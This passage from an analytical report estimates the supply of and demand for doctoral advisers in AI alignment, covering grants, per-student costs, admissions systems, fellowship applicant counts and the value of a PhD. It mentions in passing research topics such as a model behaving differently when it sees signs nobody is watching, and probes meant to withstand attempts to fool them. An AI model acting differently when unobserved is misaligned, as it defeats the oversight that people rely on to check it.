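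Courses may even make the shortage worse. Some students told the course staff that they were now more interested in safety research, and a few will presumably apply for PhDs. They will have better evidence of ability, and perhaps a letter from a professor, which participants in AI Safety Camp often lacked. Unless the number of advisers grows too, they will be competing for the same places. Running the course also took a lot of work from the teaching staff, including Natalie Abreu, who was one of Barak's four students.

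But a university can copy a course much more easily than it can add an adviser. Princeton has an advanced seminar on safety and alignment in which students debate research papers, according to Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A*. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied to Rinberg's post, offering possible help with administrative costs to other universities that want to run the Harvard course. If professors learn enough from teaching it to supervise an alignment thesis later, funding the course could be a cheap way to increase the broad count.

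### One student, one grant

At the University of Virginia, a donor is paying for one doctoral student, who will work in the Aikyam Lab run by Chirag Agarwal, an assistant professor of data science. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026), the donor is Mace AI, a Miami company that tests whether hackers could manipulate its customers' AI agents. The student will study how to understand and evaluate such agents.

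The fellowship covers only the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. A doctorate takes much longer, so the university or another donor will have to cover the rest if Mace AI does not renew it. Agarwal said the gift reflects growing recognition of Virginia's leadership in safety and alignment. One fellowship is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that companies that sell security for AI agents could start to fund doctoral students, though they will probably prefer subjects close to their products. Agarwal belongs in the broad count.

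Other professors have grants for a single project:

| Professor | University | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi | Waterloo and Carleton, Canada | $412,500 over two years, Coefficient Giving | Making AI agents safer and more reliable |
| Eugene Vinitsky | NYU | $150,974 for 2024–25, Cooperative AI Foundation | Agents that learn a new team's customs quickly |
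| Daniel Brown | Utah | $140,000, Open Philanthropy | Checking how far a system is aligned with human values |

The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) dates the first of these to December 2025. The figures for Vinitsky come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and those for Brown come from Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research*. Brown's subject is the closest to alignment, but Brown's grant would cover less than half the cost of one American doctorate. Each of the four might accept an alignment thesis, so they provisionally belong in the broad count, but a grant for one project doesn't show that alignment is central to their research.

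In Britain, King's College London also used Open Philanthropy money to hire a postdoc. The job listing, *Postdoctoral Research Associate / Fellow, Technical AI Safety*, describes a project on probes, small programs that check a language model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The researchers want to guarantee that a probe works even when someone tries to fool it. The contract ends in October 2027, so a doctoral student who started at the same time would have run out of funding partway through the degree.

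Some philanthropic money for universities funds work other than alignment. One of the larger university grants in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* is $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI trends and impacts, about four times what Texas received. Such research may help governments prepare, but it adds few people who could judge a technical alignment thesis.

University fundraisers now tell ordinary professors about these donors. In March 2026, an Ohio State fundraiser briefed faculty on grants from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). Some applicants will mostly redescribe work they were already doing. That isn't necessarily bad for students, because a robustness expert at least has to read the safety literature to write a safety proposal.

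People from the older groups have also begun to become professors at universities with no safety centre. Shi Feng, now at George Washington University, worked closely with He He and Bowman and is a good candidate for the broad count and possibly the narrow one. Karthika Mohan, who went from CHAI to Oregon State, is a weaker candidate because many people at CHAI worked on other subjects.

### Philosophy

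Philosophers can supervise work on questions that computer science departments would find hard to judge, such as whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. In October, Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that two universities had announced new groups that year.

Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics (LSE) $5.3 million, almost as much as CHAI's first grant, for a Global Priorities Research Group. Andreas Mogensen, who recently joined from Oxford, leads it with Teruji Thomas. The group will study which problems matter most, emphasizing the effects of transformative AI. It will also work on theories of value and rational choice, and on how to weigh the interests of people, animals and perhaps AI systems against each other.

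A philosophy student could write an alignment thesis there, such as one on how a machine should act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right. But a thesis on whether AI matters more than pandemics would not be about making a system behave as intended. Mogensen and Thomas therefore belong in the broad count, and only as advisers for students with a background in philosophy.

The University of Toronto's philosophy department started the Artificial Consciousness Initiative with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. Its director, Andrew Lee, wants to study what would indicate that an AI system is conscious, whether its experiences could be good or bad, and what people would owe it. The initiative also plans to study safety risks, but consciousness is a separate subject from alignment, since a system that isn't conscious could still pursue the wrong goal. Tarsney, who helped lead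 the Texas grant, is on the core team, so several of these groups seem to want the same few philosophers.

Both groups were hiring postdocs, and neither announcement mentioned doctoral places. Good Ventures has also paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those to CHAI. The centres at Carnegie Mellon, Texas and LSE all depend on closely connected donors. If those donors lost interest in university research, several centres could shrink at once. The professors would keep their posts, but might have less reason to take alignment students.

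### The advisers in each count

The table also includes the advisers at Berkeley, NYU, Cambridge, Montreal and MIT. It covers only North America and Britain. The broad column is certainly incomplete, because any professor who works on robustness or privacy might agree to supervise an alignment thesis if a good student asked. Few of the people in that column have publicly offered to supervise one.

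| University | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Russell, Steinhardt, Dragan | Abbeel, Song, Pierson, Chang; Kapoor from 2027 |
| NYU | He He; Bowman (on leave) | Ren, Kamath, Vinitsky |
| Toronto | Grosse | Duvenaud, McIlraith |
| MIT | Hadfield-Menell | – |
| Montreal | Krueger (on leave) | – |
| UT Austin | Knox (may need a co-adviser) | Stone, Mahowald |
| Carnegie Mellon | – | Kolter, Conitzer, Bajcsy |
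| Harvard | – | Casper; Barak (co-advising only) |
| Stanford | – | Barrett, Gao, Kochenderfer, Finn, Sadigh |
| Cambridge | – | Turner, Huszár, Weller |
| LSE | – | Mogensen, Thomas (philosophy) |
| George Washington | – | Feng |
| Virginia | – | Agarwal |
| Utah | – | Brown |
| Waterloo | – | Poupart |
| Carleton | – | Ganapathi |

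## How many doctoral students an adviser can take

Turning a count of advisers into a number of doctoral places starts with the size of each adviser's group. If an adviser takes students at a steady rate, two numbers determine it:

*group size = intake × years to degree*

An adviser who takes 1.5 new students a year, each of whom stays 5.5 years, will have about eight at a time (1.5 × 5.5 = 8.25). If eight is the most the adviser can manage, a student must leave before another can join. New advisers start with no students, so they can take two or three in the first year, but they can't continue at that rate.

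Money, the department's admissions quota and the adviser's time each limit how many new students an adviser can take, and the lowest of these limits is the maximum. A professor with grants for three new students and time for two can take only one if the department offers one place.

### What one student costs

The usual estimate of $300,000 for an American doctorate is now too low for many universities. The table shows the yearly cost to the funder, before overhead (the charge a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration).

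| University and circumstances | What the cost includes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama at Birmingham, engineering | Minimum stipend of $30,000, tuition, health insurance | $50,600 |
| California (Irvine), state resident on the lowest pay | Pay of $35,900, tuition, fees, health insurance | $59,400 |
| California (Irvine), non-resident on the highest pay | Pay of $52,200, tuition with the non-resident charge, fees, health insurance | $90,700 |
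| MIT, paid from a research grant | Stipend of $51,200, 45% of tuition | $81,300 |
| MIT, paid from a new start-up package | Stipend of $51,200, full tuition | $117,900 |

The Birmingham figure comes from UAB's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026). The higher California figure is based on an example that totals $102,943, with child care and insurance for dependants included, in the University of California's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026). The lower one uses the lowest pay rate for 2025–26 in the university's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*.

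MIT's tuition for 2026–27 is $66,720, according to Global Scholarships. Professors who pay a research assistant from a grant or a gift they raised get a 55% tuition subsidy, according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). But new start-up packages, which universities give new professors to set up their labs, have to cover full tuition. A new adviser without grants therefore spends about 45% more per student than one with grants.

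The MIT stipend in the table is the university's 2025–26 rate for research assistants. MIT has since raised doctoral fellowships to $52,764, but it was still negotiating research assistants' pay with their union when it announced that rate, according to its *AY2027 Stipend Levels*.

MIT charges 62% overhead on federal grants from outside the health department, according to its *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. Federal rules generally exempt tuition from overhead, so a student on such a grant would cost about $113,000 a year, or more than $600,000 over 5.5 years. Private foundations often pay a lower rate, so the same amount of money can support more students.

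Pay for graduate researchers has also risen quickly. The University of California raised its minimum rate by about 63% over three years from 2022. That may be another reason, besides the shortage of advisers, why CHAI's larger grant didn't bring more students to Berkeley.

The cost of computing per student is harder to estimate, because the members of a lab share machines. Krueger's group received $200,000 for computing at Cambridge, which is about $29,000 for each of its seven known doctoral students over their whole degrees. A student who trains large models could spend that much in weeks. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, renting eight GPUs for a year costs about $175,000, roughly twice as much as the student using them. A student who proves theorems or trains agents in small mazes needs almost no computing, so an adviser's choice of problems affects how many students the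 same grant can support.

### Who pays, and who gets a place

Departments with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors had median research spending of $10.8 million in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments. That is roughly $280,000 per professor. At the costs above, it would pay for two to five students, with nothing left for postdocs or equipment. A group of eight therefore needs an adviser who raises much more than the average, or students with their own funding.

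Many of the other students are paid to teach. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* shows that universities pay for 99% of teaching assistants in American departments, while outside grants pay for about 60% of research assistants. Teaching assistants make up 48% of supported students at public universities but only 17% at private ones. An adviser at a public university can therefore take more students than grants would cover, but those students may spend up to 20 hours a week teaching, leaving less time for the thesis.

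American universities now have less money for either kind of support. The University of California reports that new grants from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science, fell by about 25% in 2025. At MIT, federally funded campus research fell by 16% while the tax on endowment returns rose from 1.4% to 8%, according to a letter from an MIT official in The Tech (2026). MIT is also reducing its central funding for the tuition subsidy until 2028, though it has told professors they won't have to make up the difference. Research spending in computing rose by 16% in 2025, but departments were partly spending grants they had won earlier, so it may fall later.

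Many departments have already admitted fewer students. Among 63 departments that reported every year, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. For fall 2026, leading research universities cut doctoral admissions in all subjects by 15%, according to Sing Tao Daily's *研究型大學減招博士生 恐危及新一代人才培育* (2026). The Association of American Universities, which lobbies for such universities, blames declining and unpredictable federal research funding.

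Private universities may cut doctoral places before public ones do. Holden Thorp, a former university chancellor, told Axios that private universities can treat stipends as a discretionary expense, while public universities have more rigid budgets (*Grad school cuts are shrinking Ph.D. enrollment at Duke*, 2025). Doctoral enrolment had fallen by 5% at Duke, which is private, and risen by 2.5% at the public University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Two universities are limited evidence, but if Thorp is right, alignment places at MIT and NYU are less secure than those at Berkeley or Texas.

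Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut new PhD places by about half, and by about 75% in the sciences, after the federal government froze $2.7 billion of the university's funding. Gerstein (2026) reported in *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels* that admissions will return to 80% of their old level in the current round. These figures cover three divisions and exclude computer science, which belongs to the engineering school. The increase followed a campaign that raised $100 million for PhD fellowships, so donors can evidently get a quota raised when a shortage of money is the reason for it. Donors who want more alignment students could try the same with a single department if it has an adviser with time to spare.

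### The adviser's time and the tenure clock

If an adviser meets each student for an hour a week and spends another two hours on that student's drafts, experiments and other problems, eight students take 24 hours a week. The adviser also has to teach, apply for grants, sit on committees and perhaps do some research alone. Some students need much less than three hours, especially near the end of the degree, but a first-year student who has picked an unworkable problem may need more.

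*Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) reports that tenure-track professors in American computer science departments typically teach three semester-long courses a year. Nearly all the departments allow some reduction. Of those that do, 83% offer one to new faculty, and 70% let professors buy out of teaching by covering part of their salary, usually from a grant. A funder could therefore pay for an adviser's time as well as for students. This would most help alignment advisers who have plenty of good applicants and a heavy teaching load.

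Tenure makes the timing awkward. A professor hired in 2021 who admits a first student in 2022 will see that student graduate around 2027, about when the university decides on tenure. The committee will have papers to judge but hardly any graduates. A new adviser therefore has a reason to take students early, since students write papers, and a reason to be careful later, since anyone who starts in the fourth or fifth year could lose their adviser if the university refuses tenure. (Casper, at MIT, beat this timetable by a year.)

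At 1.5 students a year, the same professor has three students after two rounds of admissions and six after four, and doesn't reach the full eight until 2027. Most advisers who arrived after 2019 have only recently filled their groups or haven't yet. Cuts take just as long to have an effect, and the Computing Research Association expects that the 2025 drop in admissions won't reduce the number of new PhDs until the early 2030s.

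### Admission by committee or by a named supervisor

When a committee admits the students, as in most American departments, a student can change subject or find a new adviser if the first one leaves. But the committee may give the available places to applicants in other areas, so an alignment professor with funding and time to supervise may get no new students.

Mila, the Montreal institute that Krueger joined, works the other way round. It grants no degrees itself, according to Mila's *PhD research*, so a student has to join one of its partner universities. Every research student must also have a supervisor among its affiliated professors. The yearly process in Mila's *Supervision Requests* goes as follows:

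1. Between October 15 and December 1, applicants fill in a form and choose up to three senior professors.
2. They also apply separately to the university where each chosen professor works.
3. Professors read the requests, including some from applicants who didn't name them, and contact the people who interest them.
4. Successful applicants hear between January and April. They still need formal admission from the university.

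The computer science department at the University of Montreal requires applicants to submit the request first. Elsewhere, some Mila professors recruit only through the form and others don't use it at all. One professor recruits PhD students mainly through the yearly round and rarely at other times, according to the page *Information for Prospective Students*. An applicant who misses the deadline may therefore have to wait a year.

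This system makes the shortage of advisers easier to see. When a professor stops taking students, as Krueger has, those places disappear at once, even if the university has room. An admissions committee might still admit some of the same applicants and let them look for another adviser after they arrive. But Mila's applicants learn before they enrol whether someone wants to supervise them, and being able to name three professors gives them some protection. Another professor can also take on a strong applicant, which helps applicants with broad interests more than those who will work only on alignment.

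### Adding up all the advisers

For a group of advisers, the number of places is a sum:

*places per year = the total, over all advisers, of intake × share of time available*

Suppose 30 advisers would each normally accept 1.5 students a year. If a quarter of them are on leave and take nobody, the others provide about 34 places (30 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 33.75). An adviser who spends half the week at a company counts as half an adviser, but this is only approximate because they may prefer to look after existing students and take no new ones.

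Not all 34 students would work on alignment. If 10 of the 30 advisers are alignment-focused, they might fill all their places with alignment students, while the other 20, who are safety-adjacent, give alignment students one place in five. With a quarter of each group on leave, the alignment-focused advisers would provide about 11 alignment places a year and the others between four and five, for a total supervision capacity of about 16. Counting safety-adjacent faculty can therefore greatly increase the number of advisers while adding few alignment places.

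The assumed intake matters just as much. In 2024 the average American computer science department had about 149 doctoral students, 31 new ones and 40 tenure-track professors, according to Siek and Batten. That is 3.7 students per professor, and 0.8 new ones a year, though the averages come from slightly different sets of departments. If each adviser took 0.8 new students a year, the 30 advisers in the example would provide 18 places instead of 34, before subtracting students who work on other subjects.

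The same data can be used to test the group-size formula. If each professor takes 0.8 new students a year and a degree takes 5.5 years, each should have about 4.3 students. The actual figure is 3.7, because some students leave without finishing and some of the older ones started when departments were admitting fewer people. In 2025 the average department had 23 new students and about 136 in total, according to the Computing Research Association. If it still had 40 professors, each took about 0.6 new students and had 3.4 altogether. That is slightly more than the 3.2 the formula gives, because students admitted in years with larger intakes were still enrolled. The formula works reasonably well, but it can be inaccurate for several years after a sudden change in intake.

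Alignment advisers who recruit actively seem to take more students than the average professor. Russell advises 12 students on CHAI's list, five of them jointly. Counting each shared student as half gives 9.5, or about 1.7 new students a year. Krueger took about two a year at Cambridge. Gidel, at Montreal, mentions hiring "a few students each year" in *Prospective Students*, but also invites master's students, interns and postdocs there. The average includes professors who have no grants or are close to retirement, so 1.5 new students a year is a fair guess for a full-time adviser who wants students. That is too high for He He, who shares most of her data science students, or for Barak, who might only co-advise new ones.

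### Larger groups, postdocs and second advisers

It is hard to tell from the survey data whether students in larger groups get worse supervision. Siek and Batten found that larger departments tend to have more doctoral students per professor, but award about the same number of doctorates per professor. If two professors each graduate one student every two years, but one has three students and the other has six, the students in the larger group must be taking longer or dropping out more often, unless the group is still growing.

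That could be because advisers are overstretched. It could also be because larger departments expanded recently and many of the extra students haven't had time to graduate, or because students there take on more ambitious theses. The data are also for whole departments, so a large one could contain many small research groups. A fairer test would follow students in the same department and subject, and compare how many finish, how long they take and what they do afterwards.

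Very small groups have problems too. An adviser's only student gets little of the mutual help that CHAI's students valued. Supervision may well improve when a group grows from one student to four, even though each student sees less of the adviser. At some point the lost time with the adviser must outweigh the benefit of a larger group, but the Taulbee figures don't show where.

Postdocs can increase the number of students an adviser can take. In the example of the adviser who spends 24 hours a week on eight students, a postdoc who took over one hour per student would free eight hours, enough for four more students at two hours each. The adviser would have to spend some of that time on the postdoc, so the gain would be smaller.

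But most computer science professors have no such help. Even American departments that reported having postdocs in 2024 had only about one for every six professors. Private departments averaged 13 postdocs and public ones four, so a new adviser at a private university is more likely to find one. Across science, engineering and health, the number of postdocs rose by 6.1% in 2024 to a record 69,877, while doctoral enrolment grew only slightly, according to NSF's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026).

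A postdoc costs more per year than a student but is a smaller commitment. UAB budgets $71,233 a year for one, so two years cost about $142,000, roughly half the cost of a 5.5-year doctorate there. The money may lead to more alignment theses than a doctoral place would if the postdoc helps to supervise students funded by someone else, but it leads to none if the department has no such students.

Two busy advisers who co-supervise four students do the same work as if each had taken two, plus some extra meetings. Co-supervision helps when the advisers are short of different things. An alignment specialist with eight spare hours a week could supervise two students alone at three hours each, or five jointly at an hour and a half each if colleagues in robustness or security had the grants and the remaining time. Safety-adjacent professors could then give alignment students some of the places that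 now go to other subjects, but the specialist would have to persuade them to spend their own grants on somebody else's subject.

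## How much of the supervision gap closed

Universities in North America and Britain can probably take about 16 new alignment doctoral students a year, up from about six in 2019. Demand seems to have grown at least as fast, so the share of qualified applicants who find an adviser may be about the same as before, and the number who don't is probably larger. These estimates are rough, especially for demand.

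### Places in 2019 and 2026

Nine people are in the narrow count today. Krueger and Bowman are on leave and are taking no students, while Russell and Hadfield-Menell can reasonably count as full-time advisers. The other five count as half each: Steinhardt runs Transluce, Grosse also works at Anthropic, He He shares most of her students, Knox may need a co-adviser, and CHAI's list names Dragan as an adviser to only one student. The total is the equivalent of 4.5 full-time advisers. At 1.5 new students each, they provide almost seven places a year.

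In 2019 the narrow count included only Russell and Dragan, who would have provided three places at the same rate. This agrees with CHAI's numbers, since six students joined in 2020, its record year, and about three in five of its students work on alignment. But Steinhardt was at Berkeley by September 2020, and if Steinhardt was already taking students in 2019, that year's figure should be 4.5 places.

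The broad count adds 31 safety-adjacent professors, who might give one in five of their PhD places to alignment students. About half of them probably held faculty posts in 2019. Bowman and Grosse would also have counted as safety-adjacent then, since they worked mainly on other subjects, which brings the 2019 figure to roughly 18. One place in ten seems a fairer estimate for that year, because fewer professors thought of alignment as a thesis subject.

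| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment-focused advisers | 2 | 9 |
| The same, as full-time advisers | 2 | 4.5 |
| Their alignment places per year | 3 | 6.8 |
| Safety-adjacent advisers | about 18 | 31 |
| Share of their places for alignment | 10% | 20% |
| Their alignment places per year | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| **All alignment places per year** | **about 6** | **about 16** |

Nobody has measured the share of places that safety-adjacent professors give to alignment. If it was already one in five in 2019, that year's total would rise to about eight, and supply would only have doubled since. The 2026 total would be about six if every adviser took just 0.6 new students a year, the recent average for American computer science professors.

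The true figure could also be higher, because the list of 31 is incomplete. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a public directory for applicants, includes six people who are not among the 31: Ellie Pavlick at Brown, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, Jacob Andreas at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern and Ruth Fong at Princeton. Doubling the number of safety-adjacent advisers would raise the 2026 total to about 25. But a search for today's advisers misses people who would have taken an alignment student in 2019 and have since retired or changed subject, so the growth may be smaller than the table suggests.

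### What the applicant figures measure

The best measure of demand would be how many qualified people each alignment adviser turns away in a year, but professors rarely publish this. Some departments could work out part of it by counting the applicants who name each adviser. Emma Pierson, for example, asked people applying to Berkeley for fall 2025 to mention her in their applications, according to CHAI. Adding up these counts would overstate demand, since one person can name several professors and apply to several universities. (The Future of Life Institute refunds the application fees of people on its fellowship shortlist for up to five doctoral programs.) The total would also miss people who didn't apply because they saw that a professor was on leave.

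PhD fellowships are the next best source. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives figures for 2019, and a later Open Philanthropy page gives figures for 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* cover a newer fellowship.

| Fellowship | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
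| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | 22 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2021 | 397 | 4 | 99 |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2025 | 177 | – | – |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 17 |

The ratio in the last column is a poor guide to the shortage of advisers because it depends on how many fellows the funder chooses to pay for. Open Philanthropy's ratio more than quadrupled in two years partly because it halved the number of fellows. It then chose 11 fellows in 2022, which may have brought the ratio back down. The number of applicants, which is more informative, more than doubled at Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021 and rose by about 35% in a year at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

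Fellowship applicants may not need an adviser. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship also accepts current doctoral students who would otherwise have no money for safety research, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. Open Philanthropy sought machine learning researchers interested in AI's long-term effects, and some of its applicants would have been happy with an adviser in another subject. On the other hand, people who expect department funding may never apply for a fellowship, and the Cooperative AI scheme covers only one branch of safety research.

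Mentored research programs attract far more applicants than they accept. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic routes, cites May 2026 estimates that selective full-time programs accept 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people.

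Adding up the applicants to all these programs would count many people several times. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant describes applying to several fellowships in a single season. Many of these applicants have no interest in a doctorate. Someone with a software job might spend three months on safety research but not five years, and most of the programs require no PhD, according to the guide. The totals also leave out some people who do want a doctorate, such as students who can't move to Berkeley or London for three months.

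The same applicant's two referees show why a good candidate for a program might still struggle to get into a PhD. Neither was an academic who could compare the applicant with other people in alignment. One had managed the applicant's internship at an insurance company, which involved red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The other was a professor who had supervised the applicant's undergraduate research, which led to a first-author paper but wasn't on safety.

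### Did demand outgrow supply?

If a quarter of Open Philanthropy's applicants were qualified and looking for an alignment adviser, that would have been about 44 people in 2019 and 99 in 2021. In 2019 there were about six places, enough for 13% of them. If demand had stopped growing after 2021, today's 16 places would be enough for 16%, and the number of people without a place would have risen from 38 to 83.

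The quarter is arbitrary, but a different fraction would change both years' shares in proportion, as long as it stayed the same over time. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether demand has grown by more or less than supply, which grew by a factor of two to three in seven years, or 10–16% a year. Open Philanthropy's applicants grew by about 50% a year from 2019 to 2021. Part of that was probably because the fellowship became better known, and the same is likely true for the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose scheme was only in its second year in 2026. But publicity would have to explain most of the growth for supply to have kept up.

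Applicants have more universities to choose from than in 2019, when the narrow count included only Berkeley. Five now have at least one alignment-focused adviser who isn't on leave: Berkeley, NYU, Toronto, MIT and Texas. In November 2021, AI Safety Support held a panel where four doctoral students in the field discussed, among other topics, how to find a supervisor at a university where no faculty worked on AI safety. That is still a problem at most universities.

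Professors who supervise alignment students have also become easier to find. The Future of Life Institute keeps a page of professors and other researchers for people who want a faculty mentor, and invites professors to join by offering money for their students and postdocs. The page is most useful for finding professors in other fields who would take an alignment student but haven't said so on a department website.

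Students can now write an acceptable thesis in more subjects. A student who wants to test whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching could work with a security specialist, a language researcher or someone in robustness. But advisers are still scarcer than in the rest of AI. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which draws on a large database of publications, describes safety research as growing fast but "still a drop in the bucket" of AI research. American universities and companies lead the field, while Chinese organisations contribute a smaller share than they do in other areas of AI. Students outside North America and Britain probably have fewer advisers to choose from.

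The increase in funders has added fewer places than it might suggest. Since 2019 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences have begun to support this research at universities, and the Future of Life Institute, an older funder, has added the Buterin fellowships. A Buterin fellow gets five years of tuition and fees, an annual stipend of up to $40,000 and $10,000 for research expenses. At MIT, where research assistants earned $51,200 in 2025–26, another source would have to add $11,200 a year to the maximum stipend. Even full funding creates a place only if the obstacle was money rather than the adviser's time.

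Leave and second jobs are a large part of the problem. If all nine alignment-focused advisers worked full-time at their universities, they would provide 13 or 14 places a year, twice the present estimate. Berkeley has three of the seven advisers who aren't on leave and, by the half-time estimate, more than 40% of the places in the narrow count. Its computer science department is also one of the hardest to get into. An applicant with good alignment ideas and an average record may have no realistic chance at most of the universities on the list, however many advisers those universities have.

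Some of the time advisers spend outside their universities goes into training people. Steinhardt mentors in the MATS program with a colleague from Transluce. Their MATS page, *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, invites experienced software engineers as well as researchers, with machine learning experience "a bonus but not required". A few months of this mentoring might help an engineer more than an unsuccessful PhD application would, but it doesn't add anyone to Berkeley's doctoral program.

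### Which researchers and subjects are scarce

*Expert Survey* (2025) gives a different view of the shortage. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written papers on AI reliability and security, and received usable answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs were academics. Respondents chose areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated each from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

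The survey provides little evidence about the supply of researchers. Of 31 people who favoured work on dangerous capabilities, five (16%) volunteered in a free-text answer that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. The other 26 might well have agreed if asked. O'Brien and colleagues cite a shortage of researchers with the right technical skills as a reason for doing the survey, not as a finding. Most of the people they invited were also already in research, and those who gave up because they couldn't find an adviser would be hard to reach this way.

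A shortage of money for talented people is different from a shortage of advisers. An organisation that can't afford an experienced researcher needs a larger budget now, while more doctoral places would take years to produce one. The survey's two-year horizon also favours short projects. Ten million dollars would pay for about 33 American doctorates at $300,000 each, but none of the students would finish in that time.

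The ratings are more useful for judging which thesis subjects experts consider worthwhile. Monitoring the actions of AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability from nine raters. "Eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report the information it has even when training might reward a different answer, scored 4.25 and 3.25 from eight. Decision theory scored 3.7 and 3.2 from ten. With so few ratings, one or two people could change the order, but respondents generally preferred testing and monitoring to theory.

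This makes the broad count more valuable. Many safety-adjacent professors know how to test systems, but fewer could judge a thesis on eliciting latent knowledge. If the respondents are right about priorities, a student with a security or robustness adviser may be able to work on a high-priority problem. Students drawn to the theoretical problems are worse off because they need one of the few alignment-focused advisers, and the low tractability rating may make their work harder to fund.

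*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Pranjal Garg on December 2, 2026, analyzes what mentors outside the doctoral system want people to work on. Garg collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by four similar programs, MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Pivotal, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treated each project as a senior researcher's judgment about what the next generation should learn.

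Such a list shows which subjects have mentors, but applicants may want other subjects more. It also doesn't distinguish short projects from PhD supervision. A mentor who offers a three-month project in interpretability has not agreed to supervise a student for five years, and often works outside a university. Comparing Garg's themes with the subjects that professors supervise would help applicants. If a theme had plenty of mentors but hardly any professors, people could start on it in a program and then find nowhere to continue it as a thesis.

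### Whether a doctorate is still worth five years

All these estimates assume that people who want to work on alignment still want a doctorate. The case against doing one is that AI is changing too fast. A student who starts in 2027 and takes five or six years will finish in 2032 or 2033. By then the thesis subject may be obsolete, and other people may already have made the most important decisions about AI. Krueger had similar reasons for leaving supervision to campaign.

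Phillip Isola, who runs an AI lab at MIT, defends the degree in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (September 2026). He argues that a doctoral student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, so when the frontier moves, the student can move too. This reply works well for students whose advisers can follow them. Shah changed subject completely at Berkeley and still found people to supervise the new work. A student at a university with only one alignment adviser has less freedom, especially if that adviser knows only part of the field.

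Isola also points out that forecasts can be wrong. Someone working on cancer diagnosis who hears that AI will cure cancer in a few years could still save many lives before then, and the cure might take decades. The same uncertainty counts against Krueger's decision to stop taking students. In a footnote, though, Isola cites Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's view that people who expect very capable AI soon should choose projects that will have an effect early. This is an argument for short projects but not necessarily against a doctorate, because students publish during the degree. Hadfield-Menell's paper on cooperative games appeared in 2016, five years before he finished his doctorate.

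Isola's argument about expertise is the most relevant to alignment. Isola expects people to want humans who deeply understand each part of a system, perhaps especially if AI becomes more intelligent than they are, and expects learning a subject to take almost as long as it does now. If AI systems start to do much of the alignment work, someone will have to judge whether that work is good. But this is an argument for years of study, which researchers can also get at a company or nonprofit. A doctorate's advantage is that the student can spend those years on one problem and publish the results. Isola thinks working in public gives people more influence over the future than working in secret at a leading AI company.

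Isola was writing to students starting a doctorate in any area of AI, and doesn't compare the degree with the new alternatives in safety research. The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, with an extension of six months or more for some participants. According to cleverhack, it pays $1,250 a week, equivalent to $65,000 a year. MATS also has a residency of six months to two years for people with their own research plans, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. An MIT research assistant would need about five and a half years to earn $285,000. The residency takes up to 30 people a year, almost twice the estimated number of alignment places for new doctoral students.

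The pay makes the residency attractive to the people an alignment adviser would like to recruit, though they must already be capable researchers to get in. A 12-week program is less of a substitute for a PhD and, like Harvard's safety course, may lead some people to apply for one. Short programs can therefore increase demand for doctoral places as well as draw people away from them.

It isn't clear how many entrants now prefer the shorter routes. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, November 2026) sums up the advice of people at a conference in Oxford as "Do things. Ideally with other people." That advice fits a short team project better than a long application to graduate school, but it comes from one newcomer's conversations. The Anthropic program had about eight times as many applicants as the Cooperative AI doctoral fellowship, but the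 two differ in subject and entry requirements, so the comparison is weak evidence of what entrants prefer.

There would still be too few advisers even if far fewer people wanted doctorates. If three quarters of the 240 applicants for the 2026 Cooperative AI fellowship already had an adviser, weren't strong enough or preferred something shorter, the other 60 would still outnumber the year's alignment places by almost four to one. That count excludes anyone who wanted to study another part of the field.

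## Movement between universities, nonprofits and companies

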